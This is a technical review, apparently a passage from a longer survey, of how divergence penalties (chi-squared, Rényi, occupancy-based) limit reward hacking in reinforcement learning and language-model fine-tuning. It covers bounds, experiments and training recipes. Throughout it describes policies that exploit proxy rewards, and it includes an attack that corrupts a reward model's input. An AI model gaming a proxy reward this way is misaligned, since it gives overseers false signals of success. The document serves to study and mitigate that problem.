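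In a talk about the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explained that the reference policy stands for the behavior designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or for the data they used to learn it. A learned reward meets the definition if it is accurate on those data. If its mean squared error is at most 10% of the variance of true utility, its correlation with true utility is at least 0.9. The definition does not limit how wrong the proxy can be in states the reference policy never visits.

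### The bound

A policy's occupancy measure μ is the share of time it spends in each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for slightly less. Let μ0 be the reference policy's occupancy measure, and let E and E0 be averages over what the trained policy and the reference policy visit. For any policy that never does anything the reference policy never does,

(E[V] − E0[V]) / σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) × [ (E[U] − E0[U]) / σ_U − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ].

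- The left-hand side is the gain in true utility, measured in standard deviations of true utility under the reference policy (σ_V).
- The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, measured in the proxy's own standard deviations (σ_U).
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. It equals the average of μ/μ0 − 1 over what the trained policy visits, so it depends on the probability ratio itself, where KL divergence depends on the ratio's logarithm.
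- The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the proxy's variance that true utility doesn't account for.

Developers can't observe the left-hand side, but if they know ρ, they can calculate the right-hand side from the observed proxy gain and an estimate of the divergence. If the right-hand side is positive, true utility has risen. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing E[U] − λ√χ², with penalty strength λ = σ_U√(1 − ρ²).

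### Where the bound comes from

The proof relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If you multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products, the total is at most the square root of the first list's sum of squares times the square root of the second's.

Let u and v be U and V rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Their correlation is ρ, so the best linear prediction of u from v is ρv. The remainder, w = u − ρv, is the part of the proxy that a policy can raise without raising true utility. Under the reference policy, w has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².

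Because w averages zero under the reference policy, its average under the trained policy is

E[w] = Σ (μ − μ0) w = Σ (√μ0 · w) × ( (μ − μ0)/√μ0 ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E[w] ≤ √( Σ μ0 w² ) × √( Σ (μ − μ0)²/μ0 ) = √(1 − ρ²) × √χ².

The first sum is the variance of w, and the second equals the chi-squared divergence. Since E[w] = E[u] − ρE[v], rearranging gives the bound.

### What correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 guarantee

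Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, and the trained policy visits only the highest-scoring fraction of what the reference policy visits, with the same relative frequencies. The table gives the guaranteed change in true utility, in standard deviations.

| Fraction kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guarantee at ρ = 0.5 | Guarantee at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
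| Top 20% | 4 | 1.40 | −0.66 | 0.59 |
| Top 5% | 19 | 2.06 | −3.4 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −11.9 | −1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.9, moderate selection is certain to raise true utility, but the guarantee is lost once the policy keeps only about the top 4%. At 0.5, none of these policies has a useful guarantee. A gentler reweighting does better, but even the best one guarantees a gain of only about 0.17 standard deviations. These are worst cases, and if true utility and the proxy were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, keeping the top half would raise true utility by 0.40 standard deviations.

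The largest possible value of the bound is smaller for weakly correlated proxies, despite the factor 1/ρ. The proxy gain is at most √χ², by the same inequality, so the bound is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. This multiplier is 0.27 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.9.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the original guarantee weak and derive the exact worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the change in true utility is at least

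ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

For the top half at a correlation of 0.9, this raises the guarantee from 0.40 to 0.46. But both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so the exact version gives developers more information about how much a policy has improved but never certifies an improvement that the simpler one misses. Training with the exact version can still produce a different policy, and Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns when they optimize it directly.

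A positive guarantee may also be unattainable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both proxy reward and true utility but the bound is never above zero. The reference policy already maximizes the bound in such an environment, and keeping that policy is safe but doesn't improve true utility.

### Why penalties on actions can miss the problem

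RLHF usually penalizes differences between the choices the trained policy and the reference policy make in each situation. In a long task, tiny differences in choices can lead to very different situations. In another test environment, the policy sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so training favors slightly smaller doses. Each dose is close to one the reference policy might have given, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

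As an invented example, suppose doses vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit and the trained policy gives 0.1 units less on average. The KL divergence is then only 0.005 nats per dose. Over an episode of 5,760 doses, however, the patient receives 576 units less, while the total under the reference policy has a standard deviation of only about 76 units. If the shortfall accumulates in the body, the patient reaches a condition that the reference policy practically never produces. A penalty on occupancy measures applies directly to that condition.

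Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the problem affects almost any penalty on actions, whichever standard divergence it uses and however it is scaled. In their construction, an agent in a good state has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state, where the proxy reward is higher. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 0.2% produces a divergence of only 0.0004 nats per step, but the bad state's share of the time the agent spends in the two states rises from half to about two-thirds. With smaller chances and a correspondingly longer horizon, the penalty shrinks toward zero while the loss in true utility stays about the same.

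The two kinds of divergence are equal for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the prompts don't depend on the policy. For KL divergence, they are also equal if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Neither reason applies to an agent that uses tools or talks with a user over many turns, because other people and programs influence what it encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to start differing as such agents became common.

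### The five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The reference policies for the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments are networks trained to imitate the behavior listed.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A standard model of human driving | Average speed | Short commutes |
| Glucose | A conventional insulin controller tuned by experts | Mainly the cost of treatment | A standard measure of health risk |
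| Pandemic | Real and hand-written lockdown strategies | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Includes it |
| Tomato garden (a small grid) | A policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions | Also rewards standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Tomatoes actually watered |
| Chatbot | A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters |

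In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy without a penalty produced a policy with a much lower true reward than the reference policy. Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments, so the team trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell whether a given state and action came from the policy being trained or the reference policy. A well-trained discriminator's output equals the logarithm of μ/μ0. Training then subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the reward at each step.

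The next table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. For occupancy penalties, it shows the better of two versions, one based on states alone and one on states and actions. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
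| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.62 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as action KL | 16.94 | Not run |

The paper's main results give 7.07 for occupancy KL in the tomato garden, but its full results include 7.62 at another penalty strength. The last column isn't a strict upper bound, since one penalized policy exceeded it.

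The results strongly support measuring occupancy rather than actions. In the glucose and pandemic environments, the action penalty barely improved on the reference policy or did slightly worse, while both occupancy penalties clearly helped. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker, since χ² made a large difference only in the tomato garden and KL did better in the pandemic environment. The version of the occupancy penalty also matters. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone reached −2.18, well below the action penalty's −1.33.

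For the chatbot, the χ² penalty was mostly just more reliable than the KL penalty. Models trained with χ² beat the reference model at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, which spanned a factor of 100, while models trained with KL beat it at two. At the best strengths, GPT-4o-mini preferred the χ² models' replies to the reference model's in 52% to 54% of comparisons across runs. The KL models ranged from 12% to 54% because one of the five runs collapsed. These runs penalized χ² itself, while the theorem uses its square root, so they support chi-squared penalties in general more than this particular bound.

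### Choosing the penalty strength

Laidlaw and colleagues tried many strengths for each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do. The comparison between methods is still fair because every penalty had the same advantage, but the table shows what each can achieve with ideal tuning.

Developers can use the theorem to set the regularization strength to σ_U√(1 − ρ²) without knowing the true reward. In the traffic, glucose, pandemic and tomato garden environments, the best strength for the better version of the χ² penalty was always 0.2σ_U, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. This consistency is encouraging, but the multiple was known only after the experiments, and for the chatbot the best multiple was about 0.001.

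Small errors in estimating the correlation can also greatly reduce the true reward. A developer who believed the correlation was 0.999 would reduce the multiple from 0.2 to 0.05. In the traffic environment, that change lowered the true reward from −1,150 to −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose environment, the strongest χ² penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of −113,300, much worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A penalty that is too strong should only hold the policy at the reference, so the actual training must have departed from the objective that the theorem describes.

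Sometimes no penalty strength works. The penalty must be strong enough that hacking scores worse than truly good behavior, but weak enough that good behavior still scores better than the reference policy. These requirements conflict if good behavior is about as far from the reference as hacking is. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four small grid environments with ten runs each, comparing a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward. With the square root of χ² as the penalty and one way of choosing actions, a suitable strength existed in every run of one environment and in no runs of the other three. With another way of choosing actions, one existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four environments. The test compared only three policies per run, so a more modest improvement on the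 reference might still have ranked first.

### What developers have to know

To estimate the correlation, developers need trustworthy ratings of true utility for a sample of the reference policy's behavior. That is much easier than writing down a correct reward for every situation, but a sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and true utility equals the proxy, except in one visited state in a trillion, where a disaster lowers utility by a million. The disasters double the variance of true utility, so the actual correlation is 0.71. A developer who rated a million states would almost certainly find no disasters, measure a correlation of 1, and set the penalty to zero.

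Estimating occupancy is a second source of error. Liu and colleagues find that accurate estimates are crucial for robustness. Chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate because its value can depend mostly on a few states that are rare under the reference policy, where a discriminator has the fewest examples to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the penalty at each step because training crashed without a cap. Once a state is unfamiliar enough to reach the cap, even stranger states incur no larger penalty. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little in these environments, but the theorem no longer strictly applies to a policy trained with the cap. Laidlaw and colleagues also report true rewards rather than values of the bound, so the experiments don't show that a developer could have certified any of these improvements.

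The bound does not apply to policies that visit states the reference policy never visits, because true utility in those states could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. The problem is smaller for language models, which give every token some probability, but the chi-squared divergence of a policy that produces very unfamiliar text can still be so large that the bound is useless.

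### When the reference policy is weak

The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so if the reference policy is poor, a policy that satisfies the bound can be poor too. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make this their main criticism in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A strong penalty keeps the policy near mediocre behavior, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy, so they propose correcting the proxy.

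The method trains a policy on the proxy and shows people pairs of episodes, one from that policy and one from the reference policy. A network then uses people's preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, and the process repeats. The correction mostly lowers rewards that were too high. The reference policy provides episodes for comparison rather than limiting the trained policy, and a randomly initialized reference worked nearly as well.

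They tested this on versions of the same four non-chat environments, with some weaker reference policies. In the tomato garden, the reference had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. The repaired rewards produced better policies than penalized training on the original proxy, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalty's type and strength. In each of the three environments where they ran their own search, they chose KL between occupancy measures, which is further evidence that χ² isn't always better.

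Laidlaw and colleagues' results also support the criticism. In the traffic and glucose environments, the best penalized policies closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic environment, where the gap was much larger, they closed only 21% of it.

But repair used preference data, while penalized training on the original proxy used none. Repair used from 361 preferences per round in traffic to 6,241 in the pandemic, all of which the researchers simulated from the true reward. Another baseline combined preferences with an occupancy penalty, and repair matched or beat it. However, that baseline seems to have kept a penalty strength chosen for the uncorrected proxy, and a corrected reward should need a weaker penalty because it correlates more strongly with true utility.

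The criticism is convincing about performance but less so about safety. A guarantee relative to an acceptable reference policy can be enough for a developer who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than that policy. Reward repair depends on people recognizing bad episodes, and its own guarantee of matching the reference policy assumes noiseless preferences and comparisons that cover everything either policy might do. The repaired rewards also remained imperfect. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than during the repair, true performance eventually fell.

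## Penalties that charge more for large probability ratios

KL divergence barely changes when a policy makes a very rare event enormously more likely but still uncommon. The correlation bound avoids this weakness by using chi-squared divergence. Replacing KL divergence with a similar penalty might also prevent the heavy-tail failure, in which a policy earns unlimited proxy reward while staying very close to the reference model in KL divergence.

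### Four measures of the same change

In one example of that failure, a policy raised the probability of an extreme outcome from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the average proxy reward rose by 15. The table shows the size of this change by four measures. The averages are over what the trained policy does.

| Measure | How it uses the ratio π/π0 | Size of the change | What a budget needs to limit average reward |
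|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average log ratio | 0.0003 nats | A light upper tail |
| Chi-squared divergence | Average ratio, minus 1 | 10⁸ | Finite variance |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | Logarithm of the average ratio | 18 nats | Finite variance |
| Rényi divergence of infinite order | Logarithm of the largest ratio | 30 nats | Finite mean |

Suppose a policy makes an outcome 10¹³ times likelier than it is under the reference model, a log ratio of about 30 nats. If the policy produces that outcome once in 100,000 samples, it adds only 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence, which averages the log ratio. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so the same outcome adds about 10⁸.

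Rényi divergence is a family of measures indexed by an order a:

D_a = ln( average of (π/π0)^(a−1) under π ) / (a − 1).

Rényi divergence of order a becomes KL divergence as a approaches 1. As a approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so limiting the divergence at infinite order caps that ratio. Raising the order slightly above 1 isn't enough here, since the same change from the reference model measures 0.002 nats at order 1.1 and 7 nats at order 1.5.

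Higher orders also limit the probability of any single event more tightly. With a budget of 10 nats, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model can rise to at most 39% with KL, 0.015% at order 2, and 2.2 in 100 million with a ratio cap.

### Which tails each budget can handle

Hölder's inequality, a generalization of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits the average reward of any policy. With m = a/(a − 1),

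average of U under π ≤ exp(D_a/m) × (average of |U|^m under π0)^(1/m).

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the exact maximum of a model's average loss when its data shift within a budget. The calculation is the same with reward in place of loss. The maximum is finite exactly when the m-th moment of the upper tail is finite. At order 2, m is 2, so the reward must have finite variance. As the order approaches 1, m goes to infinity, and at order 1, which is KL, the reward must have a light tail.

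Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, as in the example. The reward's standard deviation σ is then 0.87, and no policy can raise the mean reward by more than σ√χ², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2 to 0.0003 nats therefore limits the gain to at most 0.015, a thousandth of what a KL limit of the same size allowed.

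A chi-squared penalty fails if the reward's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. For example, if the chance of a reward above x is 1/x^1.5, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. A policy that exceeds a trillion once in 100 billion outcomes then raises the mean reward by 30 with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.0001, and a higher threshold allows the same gain with even less divergence. For a power law with exponent s, the order of the divergence must be greater than s/(s − 1), which is 3 in this case. A cap on the probability ratio works whenever the mean reward is finite. With a cap of 1,000, the best a policy can do is sample from the top 0.1% of outcomes, which average 300.

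Researchers in financial risk met this problem before it came up in AI training. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, showed that any KL budget around a heavy-tailed model, however small, allows alternatives with an infinite mean. They also proved that shrinking a budget doesn't change which kinds of tail it allows. They consider measures like Rényi divergence suitable for power laws but too strict for moderately heavy tails, such as the lognormal, where such a budget excludes every alternative with a qualitatively heavier tail. This strictness is a defect for a bank that wants to imagine bad surprises, but mostly an advantage for a developer who wants to prevent extreme behavior.

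### A Rényi penalty is weaker than a Rényi budget

Limiting chi-squared divergence also limits Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²), but the two behave very differently as penalties.

A policy can sample from the reference model but keep only outcomes with reward above a threshold t. If those outcomes have total probability p(t) under the reference model, the policy makes each of them 1/p(t) times as likely, so its Rényi divergence from the reference model is ln(1/p(t)) at every order. Its average reward is more than t. If the reward has a heavy tail, then for any penalty coefficient β there are arbitrarily high thresholds at which t is much larger than β ln(1/p(t)). The average reward minus the penalty then has no upper bound, so no policy is optimal, whether the penalty is on a Rényi divergence of any order or on the largest log ratio.

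With the 1/x³ tail and β = 1,000, sampling only from the top 10⁻¹⁸ of outcomes yields an average reward of 1.5 million and a penalty of about 41,000. The Rényi penalty removes the strangest part of the KL result, in which the divergence shrinks to zero as the reward grows, but it still lets the policy move far from the reference model.

If the penalty is β times the chi-squared divergence χ², the penalized score has a finite maximum whenever the reward has finite variance σ² under the reference model. Expected reward can rise by at most σ√χ², so after subtracting the penalty βχ², the score can rise by at most σ²/(4β).

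### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a training method on chi-squared divergence. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of replies that people have compared, without a separate reward model. DPO solves the tilting formula for the reward. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, β times the log ratio of a reply equals its reward plus a constant. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices.

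χPO replaces the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. The KL term is included because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a reply's probability to zero, where the formula no longer gives the reply's reward. χPO also clips the implied difference between two rewards.

If rewards lie within a range of width R, the exact optimum under this penalty makes no reply more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference model. With KL alone, the cap is exp(R/β). For R = 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the cap from 11 to 21 with this penalty, and from about 22,000 to about 500 million with KL alone. A developer who sets β too low therefore loses much less protection than with KL alone.

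The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With the best choice of β, the trained policy's true utility falls short by at most a constant times

V_max × e^(2R) × √( C × ln(N/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and V_max limits the range of the implied rewards. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*/π0 under π*, which equals 1 + χ². If π* always gives one reply that the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000, and matching π* takes about 1,000 times as much data as matching the reference model. DPO's accuracy can instead depend on the worst-covered candidate policy, even when π* has good coverage.

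The guarantee applies to true utility, which makes it stronger than a limit on proxy reward. But it assumes that people's choices depart from true utility only through random noise, which more comparisons eventually average out, so it doesn't cover a mistake that all the raters share. It also assumes bounded rewards, and the factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know. They can still get a guarantee without knowing it, but the error bound then grows with C instead of √C.

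Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four replies. A safe reply is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output. A second reply is worth 1 and a third is worth 0, but each has a probability of only 1/(2n), so the data may well include neither. The fourth reply is worth 0 and makes up the rest of the output. Suppose n is 1,000 and the learner wrongly estimates that the third reply is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. At β = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy gives the third reply 96% of the time, while the χPO policy gives it 0.5% of the time and otherwise almost always gives the safe reply.

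Better tuning narrows this gap. With β raised to 0.145, the KL policy's average utility is 0.47, compared with almost 0.50 for χPO at β = 0.05. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that KL can fail at every β.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The table gives win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
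|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods are effectively tied in the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, but χPO degrades much less when developers train for too long or set β too low.

### The Rényi optimum and its reward bound

Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to Rényi divergences of any order above 1 and address heavy tails directly. Under a Rényi budget, they prove, the best policy has

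π(y)/π0(y) proportional to (U(y) − t)^(1/(a−1)) when U(y) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

At order 2, the ratio rises linearly with the reward. At order 10, it rises with the ninth root, so it is nearly flat above the threshold. At infinite order, it is flat, and the policy is a quantilizer.

They credit the cutoff with limiting the influence of extreme rewards. This seems wrong, because the cutoff removes only outcomes that score *below* it. The protection comes from the ratio's slower growth above the threshold. In the earlier example, a million ordinary sentences had rewards between 0 and 100 and one adversarial sentence had a reward of 100,000. Suppose developers want to raise the average reward of the ordinary sentences from 50 to 90:

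| Method | How often the adversarial sentence appears |
|---|---|
| KL | Almost always |
| Rényi, order 2 | 2.2% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.0013% |
| Quantilizer | 0.0005% |

If the adversarial reward were a million instead, the figure for order 2 would rise to 18%, while the quantilizer's wouldn't change.

Their reward bound covers sub-Weibull distributions, whose chance of an extreme value beyond x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a factor of 2, for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to a normal tail and 1 to an exponential one. Below 1, the family includes heavy tails but still excludes power laws. For any policy, the gain in average proxy reward is at most

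C × ( 2^(1/θ) × (D_a + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C now measures the scale of the rewards and c depends on a and θ. For a fixed budget, this is finite, so unlimited proxy reward is impossible. It also grows only as a power of the divergence, whereas the limit from Hölder's inequality grows exponentially.

The constants make the bound very loose when the divergence budget is small. If the probability of a reward above x is exp(−√x), θ is 0.5 and C is about 5. At order 2, the bound on the gain is then about 1,600 even at zero divergence, where the policy can't have gained anything. The simpler bound, σ√χ², is correctly zero there.

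A corollary applies the bound to best-of-n, whose Rényi divergence is at most ln n at every order, so its proxy reward can grow no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). With the exp(−√x) tail, the best of 1,000 samples has an average reward of about 58, and the best of a million about 209. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but this conclusion is about proxy reward. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, the true utility of best-of-n usually rose and then fell when errors were moderately heavy-tailed, even though the ratio cap held throughout.

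### Two experiments with Rényi penalties

The experiment that produced the collapse under KL described earlier, with proxy scores raised to high powers, also tested Rényi penalties. Its proxy reward model had 0.5 billion parameters, and its gold reward model had 1.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on example conversations and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using four replies per prompt and Rényi orders from 1 (KL) to 10. Every ten steps, they tested the policy on 128 new prompts.

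At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then leveled off instead of collapsing. The researchers also added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, and the gold reward leveled off again. They ran this test only at even orders from 2 to 10, so it doesn't show that KL would have done worse.

The second experiment used the attack in which a reward model interprets the policy's token numbers with the wrong vocabulary. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,000 prompts with eight replies each. The reward model under attack had 8 billion parameters and received only the reply as input. The experiment compared a KL penalty with penalties of orders 2 and 4. With both orders, a second reward model's score rose along with the attacked model's and then leveled off, whereas under KL it declined.

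This second score is a weak stand-in for true utility. It came from an older, smaller reward model that was given the decoded text without the prompt, so a response could score highly without answering the question.

### Whether β = 1 means the same thing for each penalty

Both experiments fixed β at 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same β is a stronger penalty at higher orders. For example, if a policy shifts a normally distributed reward without changing its spread, the Rényi divergence of order *a* is *a* times the KL divergence. A Rényi penalty of order 10 with β = 1 then restrains that shift as much as a KL penalty with β = 10.

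A stronger KL penalty might therefore also have stopped the policy before the gold reward fell, as a larger one did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The comparison lacks KL runs with β from 2 to 10 or higher, which would test this. Zhang and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which avoids the problem of units, and again only the KL runs turned downward. But unless the Rényi runs reached the proxy rewards at which the gold reward began to fall in the KL runs, this plot doesn't show whether the type of penalty or its strength made the difference.

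Experiments that did vary β suggest a smaller difference. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot runs, chi-squared was only slightly better than KL when each was at its best strength, but it worked at more strengths. The summarization results for χPO and DPO show the same pattern. Neither study designed its rewards to be heavy-tailed, so KL may do worse than these results suggest when extreme rewards are common.

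The divergence is also hard to measure. In the opening example, the 18 nats come entirely from one outcome in 100,000. A developer who samples 1,000 outcomes will miss it 99% of the time and estimate a divergence near zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated Rényi divergence from only 16 prompts. High-order divergences depend even more on the rarest samples, so a low estimate is poor evidence that a policy has stayed within its budget.

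### Whether true utility is safe

The mathematics that bounds proxy reward also limits how far true utility V can fall if developers apply it to the lower tail of V. The bound on proxy reward doesn't provide this limit by itself. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) gives the exact minimum average within a budget of this type, and this minimum is finite under the matching moment condition. At order 2, true utility can fall by at most σ_V√χ², where σ_V is its standard deviation under the reference model.

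In an earlier example, outcomes with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ had a true utility of −10⁹, and a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats lowered average utility by 10,000. If true utility V otherwise has a standard deviation of 1, limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence to 0.0003 nats keeps the fall to about 0.02. This is a large improvement over KL, but at 10 nats the limit on the fall is 148 standard deviations, which is too weak to be reassuring.

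Whether true utility rises depends on how hard the policy optimizes. Under a chi-squared penalty strong enough that no outcome's probability reaches zero, each outcome's optimal probability ratio is 1 + (U − average U)/(2β). True utility then rises by its covariance with U divided by 2β, regardless of tail shape. Suppose true utility V is uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of V and has the 1/x³ tail. At β = 1.25, true utility rises by 0.4 and the error by 0.3. Under a KL penalty, this example has no optimal policy.

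As β shrinks, the policy stops producing low-scoring outcomes and the threshold t rises. The optimal policy is then a mixture of policies that each select outcomes above a threshold of at least t. Kwa and colleagues proved that such selection returns true utility to the reference model's average when the error is independent and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The gain of 0.4 therefore disappears, while the proxy reward grows without limit. If developers weaken a chi-squared penalty enough, catastrophic Goodhart still occurs, which supports Kwa and colleagues' remark that the problem is not specific to KL.

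### What the stronger penalties give up

Limiting large ratios also limits the learning of rare skills. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, χPO with R = 1 and β = 0.1 can raise the success rate to at most 1.1%, whereas KL with the same β raises it to 96%. Reaching 50% requires a β of about 0.002 with χPO and 0.145 with KL.

For a pass-or-fail reward, these two policies are identical. Each penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer by one factor and that of every failing answer by another, and a 50% pass rate fixes both factors. The choice of divergence then changes only the β that developers need to reach that rate. It can improve the result only when rewards take more than two values, because the penalty then affects how strongly the policy favors the highest ones.

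Long replies raise a different problem because small changes to each sentence add up. Suppose a reference model chooses equally between two phrasings of each sentence, and training teaches it to choose the clearer one 60% of the time. Over 500 sentences, this harmless improvement produces a KL divergence of 10 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 3 × 10⁸, a Rényi divergence of 20 nats at order 2, and a largest log ratio of 91 nats. All four figures are higher than those for raising the extreme outcome's probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Under any of the four measures, a budget large enough for the clearer writing is therefore also large enough for the extreme outcome.

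## Training methods that reset or drop the reference model

The optimist argument assumes that developers penalize divergence from a reference model that behaves acceptably. They usually do when the reward is learned, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF. But in training for mathematics and other reasoning, many developers have removed the penalty, and several who keep it periodically replace the reference model with the current version of the model they are training.

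### Recipes without a penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO without a KL term to train base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to reason. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their larger model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a DeepSeek model built on the same base, and needed about a tenth as many training steps. Adding KL terms to the 7-billion-parameter run lowered benchmark scores and made answers lengthen less. The team left the KL term out because it slows training, uses computing power, and adds settings to tune.

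*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unsuited to training models to write long chains of reasoning. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, but a model learning to reason at length can end up far away, so the restriction "is not necessary". This explains why a penalty might hinder training, but not why training is safe without one. For safety, *DAPO* relies on a reward that checks final answers by rule, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model.

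Several other training recipes also omit the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among them. The developers of Skywork-OR1 tried a penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model, but dropped it after finding that the divergence soon fell toward zero while AIME scores stopped improving. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty, and *DeepTool* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero for a model that uses tools. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 as further examples.

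Most of these are open projects, so they are weak evidence about what the leading closed laboratories do. *DAPO* said in March 2025 that OpenAI's post about its o1 reasoning model concealed key training details.

### Recipes that keep a small one

DeepSeek kept a penalty when it trained R1 and R1-Zero, with a β of 0.001, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 0.0001 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Light-R1 and Logic-RL also keep a penalty, according to the survey, as does Kimi K2, according to Ackermann and colleagues.

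NVIDIA's team thinks the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to raw base models. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, and they found that a small penalty kept its outputs varied and its training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports a stabilizing effect, in experiments that trained models from scratch and so had no original model to stay close to. The penalty in those experiments measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch. Without it, GRPO got worse over training when the reward came only at the end of a task.

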